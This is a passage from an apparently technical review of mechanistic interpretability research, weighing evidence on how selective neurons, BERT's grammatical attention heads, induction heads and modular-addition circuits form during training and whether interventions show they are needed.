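The first two rows show the pattern expected of a vestige, because the network benefits from selectivity in its first epoch and can lose it afterwards with little harm. Biderman and colleagues cite these results and call selectivity "a side effect of the training process", but suppressing a mere side effect in the first epoch would not have harmed the network. The results suggest a different origin for selective neurons, which seem to help early in training and then persist.

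In the last row, a network that missed the early burst of selectivity still reached normal accuracy once the penalty was removed, so the aid is less essential than it first appears. Lasting harm required both a missing burst at the start and a penalty that continued afterwards. The network may have had its burst late or learned the task another way, but accuracy alone can't show which.

The strength of the penalty mattered too. When it was applied from the start, accuracy was about normal at α = −1, somewhat lower at −5, and much lower at −10 and −20. This largely reconciles the two studies, since ResNet18 did best at α = −1. If average selectivity is 0.3, a penalty of −20 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the prediction error of an untrained network that guesses among 1,000 classes, which is about ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. In the first epoch, the penalty may therefore affect training nearly as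 much as the classification error does.

So the harm might come from any disturbance at a fragile stage of training. Other researchers have done lasting damage to networks by giving them corrupted data early in training. Ranadive and colleagues also found that both suppressing and promoting selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often in the first epochs, as a general disturbance might. Researchers could test this explanation by penalising some irrelevant property just as strongly from the start. If that did equal harm, the original experiment would provide little evidence about selectivity.

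Ranadive and colleagues offer a plausible but speculative explanation for why selectivity in particular would help early in training. At that stage, the early and late layers of ResNet-50 represent images in similar ways, which suggests that the network is close to linear, doing little more than adding up weighted inputs. The network also has connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. A signal for "goldfish" in an early layer could therefore travel almost directly to the output and provide a crude first solution.

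Calling the selective neurons in the finished network a "vestige" also assumes that they are the ones that helped at the start. The study tracked average selectivity for each group of layers, which could stay the same while different neurons became selective. Individual parts can also change roles. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed two fixed sets of attention heads across checkpoints of a language model on a task with a repeated name. One set, which writes names to the output, was already harmful during an early phase when the model did worse than chance. The other, selected from a later checkpoint because it suppresses the repeated name, became strongly helpful only later. Suppressing a set of heads from the start of training may therefore remove a quite different function from the one a researcher saw at the end.

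### Attention to grammar in BERT

The second case concerns BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words. Unlike GPT-2, it can use the words on both sides of the gap. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

Studies of trained models had already shown that these heads' attention could be used to work out a sentence's grammar, and that removing them hurt performance more than removing other heads. But in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) considered this weak evidence that BERT needs such attention to learn grammar, because the heads could be left over from earlier in training and the rest of the network could have come to depend on them.

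They used two measures, one internal and one external. The internal measure, the unlabelled attachment score, is the share of words for which an attention head's strongest link is to the word's grammatical parent, the word it modifies. Different heads specialise in different relations, so the score uses the best head for each kind of relation.

The external measure, BLiMP, is a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, only one sentence is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

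Chen and colleagues first compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with higher attachment scores did not reliably have lower loss or better BLiMP scores, perhaps because the models varied too little.

Next, they trained three BERT models of their own and followed them through training. In all three, the loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the attachment score jumped and then levelled off. Shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling, the BLiMP score began to rise sharply. To locate such jumps, they looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upwards most:

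bend at t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The bend at a given step is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ steps. If a score measured every Δ steps went from 0.20 to 0.25 to 0.60, the bend at the middle point would be 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

Such jumps can be an illusion, because a score that counts only right and wrong answers may leap when the model's probabilities gradually cross a threshold. Chen and her colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures, such as the relative probability of the acceptable sentence, and the jumps remained. The attention pattern appeared before the grammatical ability, which fits the idea that the ability depends on it. But some other change during the same drop in loss could have produced both, with the ability taking longer to show.

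### Suppressing and promoting grammatical attention

To test the dependence, Chen and colleagues added a regulariser:

loss = error on hidden words + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over every pair of words i and j that an automatic parser links as grammatical parent and child. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j across all heads, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative λ rewards it.

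Promotion made the attachment score jump earlier, and BLiMP also rose earlier. BLiMP began to rise before the attachment score had levelled off, so a moderate amount of grammatical attention may be enough for BLiMP to improve. Under suppression, neither score clearly jumped. The table gives averages over three seeds per setting.

| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
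|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training raised the loss by 0.25 at 100,000 steps, so the model's typical probability for the right word was about 22% lower than normal (e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78). Early in training, however, the suppressed model was briefly ahead of the others. Its loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the big drop in a normal run.

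Chen and colleagues think the suppressed model learned an alternative strategy that relied more on distant words and less on local grammar. To check this, they hid one word in passages of different lengths and measured how well the model could restore it. Under suppression, the model first improved on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. It also paid less attention to nearby words. If the two strategies compete, briefly suppressing grammatical attention might let the model benefit from both.

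Of the release times tried, lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave the best loss, and grammatical attention then appeared sooner and more strongly than in a normal run. When suppression lasted much longer, the jump in grammatical attention did not appear during the runs. The worst time to lift the penalty was during the sharp drop at around 6,000 steps, which hurt every measure of the model's quality.

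### How far does the BERT result go?

Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is "necessary" for the model to develop grammatical abilities, but their regulariser might not isolate grammatical attention. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty also affects heads that simply attend to nearby words. Perhaps the suppressed model did worse on grammar because it was less able to attend to neighbouring words. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

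Chen and her colleagues acknowledge that the intervention could affect something closely associated with grammatical attention. They answer that it targets grammatical structure as specifically as possible, and that when they shifted the timing of the jump in grammatical attention, the rise in BLiMP scores consistently followed it. This is better evidence than a single drop in performance, because we wouldn't expect unrelated damage to the network to reproduce that order. However, attention to nearby words might shift together with grammatical attention, so the timing doesn't rule it out as the cause.

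The results for the promoted models also suggest that the suppressed models lost something more specific than general language ability. The promoted models were worse than the suppressed ones at predicting hidden words (a loss of 2.39 against 2.02) and on GLUE, a set of language tasks for which each model received extra training (0.59 against 0.69), but their BLiMP score was normal. A regulariser can therefore do a lot of general damage without lowering BLiMP. However, promotion may have helped with grammar, and the general damage may have cancelled the gain.

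Even if the regulariser affected only its target, calling grammatical attention "necessary" would be too strong. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models still chose the acceptable sentence in 67% of pairs. Guessing gives 50%, so they kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over chance (17 of 24 percentage points). By 300,000 steps they kept about half (12 of 25 points). Some pairs may be solvable from word associations alone, in which case these figures overstate how much grammar the models learned. On GLUE, the suppressed models had almost caught up by 300,000 steps, scoring 0.73 against 0.74. Grammatical attention seems to help considerably with some grammatical distinctions, but many useful abilities developed without the usual amount of it.

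The comparison also rests on only three seeds per setting, so one unusual run could change the average noticeably. At 100,000 steps, the standard errors for BLiMP are 0.02 for the normal models and 0.03 for the suppressed ones. The combined error is about 0.036, which makes the fall of 0.07 about 1.9 standard errors. Chen and colleagues count this as statistically significant by a one-sided test. The difference in loss is much more certain, since its errors are only about 0.01.

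The benefit of brief suppression is the weakest of the findings. It was a 0.02 reduction in loss at 100,000 steps, and it had disappeared at 300,000. The researchers chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, the same figure they then reported. The reported benefit is therefore probably a little too large, as is the score of the best of many candidate circuits. Brief suppression may have sped up training without leading to a better model. The internal representations of briefly suppressed models became about as similar to those of normal models as normal models with different seeds were to each other. Their outputs, however, still differed from those of normal models by more than the outputs of normal models differed across seeds.

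These experiments test only part of the origin claim. They show what BERT can learn without grammatical attention, but not whether grammatical attention forms in a normal run because it lowers the loss or because it is easy to learn. Chen and colleagues suspect that simplicity plays a part, since networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Suppressing grammatical attention can't distinguish these reasons, because the penalty stops it from forming in either case.

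### Newer ways to intervene

In both cases, promoting the structure made the network worse at its main task, but promotion doesn't always do this. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tested a regulariser that favours modular wiring, in which separate parts of a network handle separate parts of a task. The regulariser helped networks find a modular solution when the task had one, and they could still learn a non-modular solution when it didn't. But the amount of data needed to find the modular solution grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the network has to learn from examples which outputs don't depend on which inputs, and the regulariser doesn't provide that information. The success of promotion therefore depends on the regulariser's strength, whether the structure suits the task, and whether the network has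 enough data to find it.

A regulariser also gives the network a second goal, which is one reason its side effects are hard to rule out. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) leaves the loss alone and blocks certain changes to the weights instead. At each step it replaces the gradient g with

g − UUᵀg

where the columns of U are the directions to block. With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and a block on the first direction, what remains is (0, 4). The network can still change its second weight but not its first. In a real network, a direction usually involves many weights at once.

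The experiment trained one-layer transformers with 13,472 weights on a small copying task, in which the network has to find an earlier token and repeat what came after it. An ordinary run's recorded updates supplied the directions, which were ranked by how much they affected the network's outputs. The suppressed run then used the same starting weights and the same data. Because each suppressed network is paired with an ordinary one, differences between seeds can't be mistaken for effects of the suppression. That was a real concern with BERT, which had three seeds per setting.

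A drawback of this method is that a direction in weight space has no obvious meaning. The BERT regulariser has a clear target, attention between grammatically linked words, even if it also affects other things. Blocking a direction prevents a particular set of weight changes, and researchers still have to work out which structure those changes would have built. The network may also be able to build much the same structure through weight changes in other directions. The runs stopped at step 10,000, so they can't show whether the suppressed networks would eventually have recovered.

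## Do induction heads explain how language models learn from context?

The copying task in *Mode Dynamics* is a simple version of something language models do constantly. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", a good model predicts "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. An induction head is an attention head that makes this kind of prediction by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that such heads might account for most of what language models learn from context. Several groups have since tested this explanation by observing or altering training, and the explanation has changed a good deal over that time.

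In-context learning means that a model uses the text in front of it to do better, with no change to its weights. One way to measure it is to give a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", and count the right answers. This is few-shot learning. The other way is to check how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, mostly used the late-token measure:

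in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

If the loss is 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). This difference in loss combines the effects of every use of context, so we can't tell from it which use improved.

### Two heads and four tokens

Suppose a text begins "Ada Byron met Ada", and each word is a single token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there into the current position's list of numbers.

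| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing |
| 2 | Byron | "comes after Ada" |
| 3 | met | "comes after Byron" |
| 4 | Ada | "comes after met" |

The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "Ada" at position 4, with the information added at earlier positions. It attends to position 2, the best match, and copies that position's token towards the output, which raises the score of "Byron" as the next word. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

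Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that does this matching and copying on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. Because the sequence is random, knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help predict the next one.

More than one mechanism fits this definition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different route, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position number, 1. The induction head then attends to the next position, 2. Both routes end with the same head attending to the same token.

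### The jump of 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, which for large models is only 1% to 2% of the way through. The models had always predicted the 500th token better than the 50th, but the gap in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models, which cannot form a two-layer circuit, showed neither the abrupt improvement in in-context learning nor the faster fall in loss.

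The changes in individual predictions also fit the induction-head explanation. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had come up before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The error is stronger evidence than the improvement, because many mechanisms could improve predictions of repeated names but far fewer would make this mistake.

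The timing could still be misleading. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be the moment when models learn to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. To get beyond timing, they changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In their modified models, each key is a mixture of a position's own key and its neighbour's:

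new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head has its own value of s, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned during training. If s is close to 0, "Byron" at position 2 carries the key of "Ada", and one head can do the matching without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual.

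The one-layer result is evidence against the layer-combining explanation, since a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with. But the change makes it easier for a head to use any pair of neighbouring tokens, whether for induction or something else, and Olsson and colleagues made the change only in one- and two-layer models.

Their strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models that consist only of attention heads, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They had no ablations for the large models, and they graded their own case accordingly:

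| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, ordinary | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating in the bottom right cell may be too high. Each model had a single training run, and the large ones had about 15 checkpoints each, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. In a large model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. This makes a wider role plausible, but the examples are too few to establish how large that role is. Olsson and colleagues also warn that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change after the jump, even while the score stays the same.

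### Why the jump is sudden

To find out what causes the jump, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on a task that needs little besides matching and copying (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024). Each input contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network has to give that character's label. The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

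Accuracy first stalled at 50%, because the network had learned to use its context only to narrow the five possible labels to the two in the sequence, and it guessed between those. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. So even in this tiny network, induction accounts for only part of what the network learned to do with its context.

All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one after training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head did almost no harm. Accuracy was still about 98% when only the strongest head was left on, and about the same when only the other seven were. The small effect of removing one head therefore does not show that the head matters little.

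Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each head. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full network, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't needed to learn the task. The head that learned fastest by itself was also the strongest in the full network. It may have become the strongest because its starting weights let it learn faster than the others. This doesn't explain the second-strongest head, which was the third slowest when it trained alone. It may have learned sooner in the full network because the strongest head had already formed.

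These networks developed redundant heads even though they had no dropout. Redundancy alone is therefore poor evidence for Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The suggestion could still be right, because the heads here all work at once, while those in GPT-2 small take over when others fail.

The first-layer heads also had a role that is not apparent from the finished network. Early in training, they helped lower the loss by sending information directly to the output. By the end, cutting this direct connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the heads mattered because of what they passed to the induction heads.

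Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied the jump using a method they call clamping, which overwrites chosen activations at every step of training. Unlike the regularisers used on BERT and on image classifiers, clamping adds no extra term to the loss. If a researcher clamps a head so that it attends perfectly to the previous token from the first step, the network has to learn only the rest of the circuit. If it still stalls for as long as before, learning to attend to the previous token didn't cause the delay.

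They used such experiments to identify three sub-circuits, each of which develops smoothly. One copies the label to the output. They found that copying, like matching, affects the timing. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

A simplified calculation shows how a circuit can emerge suddenly even when its parts improve smoothly. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of the strengths of its three parts, a × b × c. When each part is at 0.1, the circuit is at 0.001, and the slope for improving any one part is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When each part reaches 0.5, the circuit is at 0.125 and the slope is 0.25, 25 times as steep. Gradient descent takes larger steps when the slope is steeper, so progress is very slow at first and then very fast. If a researcher fixes one part at its full strength of 1 from the start, the slope for each of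 the other two begins at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the jump comes earlier.

A mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time this took grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it take about four times as long. This is a claim about how training produces the induction head, since it derives the timing from the training process, but so far it applies only to the simplified setting.

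### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a model can lose in-context learning after acquiring it, whereas the 2022 account suggests that the ability lasts. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by one without a label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could get the right answer either by looking for a matching character in the sequence or by remembering the label in its weights.

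To test in-context learning alone, they assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that memory didn't help and guessing was right 50% of the time. To test memory alone, they left matching characters out of the context. In-context learning appeared first, peaked and then faded, while memory slowly improved. The training loss fell throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the decline. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, but an earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000, before the peak, and so missed the decline too.

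In-context learning and memory seem to compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept their in-context learning for longer, but width may simply help in-context learning directly. To check, Singh, Chan and colleagues trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two strategies. Extra width consistently improved memory but not in-context learning, which suggests that it had helped by reducing competition when the data allowed both.

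They also found that a penalty on large weights could keep in-context learning from fading, at least for as long as they trained. The penalty worked when applied to the image-processing layers or to the blocks that process each position separately, where networks are thought to store facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. In this task, such a penalty can determine which of two successful strategies survives.

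Singh, Chan and colleagues tracked behaviour, not induction heads, and did not test large language models. Natural language also has properties that delay the fading, such as a large vocabulary in which most words are rare. They think this may be why nobody had reported the effect in large models. Their result is a real example of an ability that was useful during training and is gone from the finished network, but it doesn't show that language models are about to lose their ability to learn from context.

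Why does in-context learning appear at all if training eventually favours something else? *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer. The networks it studies end up with a hybrid strategy, in which the network stores which label belongs to a character but depends on that label appearing somewhere in the context. This hybrid competes with in-context learning and eventually replaces it, yet the two share some of their parts.

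The slow growth of the hybrid helps in-context learning to appear because the two share parts. In the paper's setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself. It is therefore true but incomplete to say that it formed because it lowered the loss, since it appeared when it did partly because the hybrid, its rival, was still developing. The paper also models this interaction mathematically and uses the model to find a setting where in-context learning emerges and then lasts.

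### Heads that change their job

Literal induction can't complete "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", because "tall" has not occurred before and "short" is nowhere in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Researchers have found attention heads whose output seems to encode the task itself. When they record these heads' average output on prompts about opposites and add it to the model's activations on an unrelated prompt, the model tends to give an opposite. They call this output a function vector and the heads function-vector heads.

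Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Some heads do both jobs to some extent, so ablating induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, and earlier experiments may have attributed these heads' effects to induction. When Yin and Steinhardt left the overlapping heads intact, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance far less than ablating function-vector heads did. The difference was greatest in the larger models.

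The 2022 result could still hold for the late-token measure, on which it mainly rested. Names and phrases often recur in long texts, so induction could explain much of the advantage at the 500th token while contributing little to a task like naming opposites. But people who call in-context learning a remarkable ability usually mean few-shot learning, and the original explanation looks wrong for that in larger models.

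Induction heads remain important for tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models predicted artificial token sequences from patterns in the context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance. A model with 3 billion weights also became much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm. The larger model may have had another mechanism to fall back on, but one model is too few to establish a trend with size.

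Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. They speculate that induction makes it easier for a model to learn the more complicated function-vector mechanism that later takes over. If so, induction could be important during training but contribute almost nothing to the trained model's few-shot performance.

This speculation isn't the only possible explanation. A head that already attends to useful earlier positions might be a convenient place for the new mechanism to form without being necessary for it. Researchers could test this by preventing induction heads from forming. If function-vector heads still appeared elsewhere at the usual time, that would be evidence against the stepping-stone idea. If they appeared late or not at all, that would support it, provided the intervention hadn't damaged the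 model in some other way.

### Tracing induction heads to training data

Researchers can also speed up or delay the formation of induction heads by changing only the network's training data. The hard part is finding the training examples that matter. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how training on one example affects a chosen quantity. The quantity they chose was how strongly a particular head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences.

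The idea follows from gradient descent. A step of size η on example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where ∇L(z) lists the slopes of the loss on that example. If ∇f lists the slopes of f, the step changes f by approximately

change in f ≈ −η × ∇f · ∇L(z)

Take a head with only two weights, and let ∇f be (2, 1) and ∇L(z) be (−3, 1). The product ∇f · ∇L(z) is −6 + 1 = −5, so f rises by 5η and the example makes the head better at induction. The full method also corrects for the curvature of the loss:

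influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here H is a table of how the slopes change as the weights change. Calculating it exactly for a language model would take far too much computation, so Chen, Luo and Pan approximate it and include only the weights of the head they are studying.

They applied this to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from the thousand training steps in which the head formed and picked the top 100,000. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as code, mathematical markup, lists and sometimes gibberish that repeats the same few letters. The most influential tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

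Chen, Luo and Pan then retrained the models without roughly the top tenth of the samples, and the induction heads formed later or more weakly during the window. When they duplicated those samples instead, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding random samples had almost no effect. As a stricter control, they added samples that matched the selected ones in repeated word sequences, subject area and other properties. These helped less than the selected samples did, so the method finds something more specific than repetition.

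This comes close to the test proposed earlier for the claim that a circuit formed because it lowered the loss: removing the examples on which the circuit helps. The results support the claim only on timing, since the altered models eventually reached about the same induction scores as the normal one. In another experiment, the heads kept developing even when the model learned from only 5% of the samples in a crucial stretch of training.

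Chen, Luo and Pan call the selected samples "necessary", which is too strong if induction heads form without them. Their own explanation fits better: almost all text contains some repetition, so almost all text encourages induction heads to form, and the selected samples only do so more strongly. To find out whether the heads need repetition at all, researchers would have to train a model on text with almost none, which would be hard to find because ordinary prose often repeats names.

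The timing of the change matters as well. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), researchers kept the starting weights and data order the same across runs but gave extra weight to the same induction examples at different stages. When they did this during critical stages, induction heads formed as early as step 5,000, instead of at about step 7,000. This is compatible with the Pythia experiments, where it hardly mattered which part of training the influential samples were taken from, as long as the model read them while the heads were forming.

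Chen, Luo and Pan also had another language model extract patterns from the top samples and write programs that generate artificial text containing them. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% in all four Pythia models. Patterns found with the 14-million-weight model raised the 160-million-weight model's score by 9.8%, while those found with the larger model itself raised it by only 2.6%. The researchers conclude that the useful patterns are the same for models of different sizes. That would be convenient, because small models take less compute to study, but the surprising result that the smaller model's patterns worked better than the larger model's own comes from a single comparison.

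When induction heads appeared earlier or later in training, so did in-context learning, according to a late-token measure similar to the one from 2022. Chen, Luo and Pan describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, though they admit that a hidden common cause remains possible. Repetitive text is an obvious candidate, because it trains every way of using earlier tokens, not only induction. Removing it could therefore weaken in-context learning by several routes. Researchers could separate these routes by adding the same repetitive samples while clamping the induction heads' output to zero throughout training. Any in-context learning that still appeared sooner would have to come from something else.

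The intervention had less consistent effects in the larger Pythia models. In the model with 14 million weights, it pushed most heads in the same direction, and induction heads stayed induction heads. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads lost much of their induction behaviour, with one score falling by 0.26, while others gained induction behaviour. The data may therefore explain why a model develops induction but not why a particular head ends up doing it.

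## Does a reverse-engineered arithmetic algorithm explain why training finds it?

It is hard to explain why training produced a circuit when people still disagree about what the circuit does, as they do with induction heads in large models. Small networks trained on modular addition avoid much of this difficulty because researchers understand their mechanism unusually well. These networks also need so little compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times. If knowing a mechanism were enough to explain why training finds it, it should be enough for these networks.

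Modular addition wraps around, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In general, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P, called the modulus. The network receives a and b as unrelated symbols, so nothing about the symbol for 5 marks it as one more than 4.

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks could fit every training example of such a task, fail on new ones, and then solve those too after much more training. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reproduced it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), training a one-layer transformer with P = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training example right, but it did badly on the remaining pairs for about 10,000 passes through the training data, after which its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

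### Adding on a circle

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds numbers by rotating them. It turns each number n into an angle w × n, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go round the circle. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

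sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when the angle is zero, which happens when c is the right answer.

Take 9 + 5 on a clock face, with k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. The number 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give

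cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, while 3 gets 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With P = 113 and only frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

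The evidence for this algorithm goes well beyond matching outputs. Of the 512 neurons in the transformer's main processing block, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those 433 with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, as we would expect if the rest were mostly noise.

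### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could look for them at earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the output except the five frequencies. It is low if the trigonometric circuit can do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the five frequencies. It is low if the network can get those examples right without the circuit, by memorising them.

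| Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network first memorises its examples. It then builds the trigonometric circuit over thousands of passes, while the training and test losses change little. It improves suddenly only at the end, when it sheds the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that drowns out the general one on new inputs until the two are about equally strong.

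These measures show how a correct account of a mechanism can help researchers study training. Without knowing the five frequencies, a researcher would have seen nothing happen for 8,000 passes. But the frequencies come from the finished network, so the measures can only be computed after training. Nanda and colleagues concede that they can't predict when the jump will happen. Restricted loss also tracks only the circuit that remained at the end, so it would not have shown a circuit with other frequencies that grew for a while and then faded.

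The measures show when the circuit formed but not why. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay caused it to form, because the sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit was forming and fell faster during the jump. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

### A different algorithm with the same answers

Training can find algorithms other than the trigonometric one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two types of one-layer transformer on addition with P = 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed so that both numbers always had the same weight. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. The standard transformer used the algorithm described above, which the paper calls the Clock, while the one with fixed attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

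The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway between the centre and 7. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1, directly opposite 7. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

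The scores for an answer c at one frequency are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 but zero for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 11 and 5 add up to 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. The network solves it by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

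"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One compares how the score changes when a's representation changes slightly with how it changes when b's does. The Pizza adds the two representations before doing anything else, so the effects should be the same, and their similarity was 99.4% in the fixed-attention network. The Clock multiplies the representations, so the effect of changing a depends on b, and the similarity was 33.4% in the standard network.

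The other measurement asks whether the network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers:

distance irrelevance = average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b / spread among all pairs

If the distance a − b determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same distance have similar scores and the ratio is low. The ratio was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

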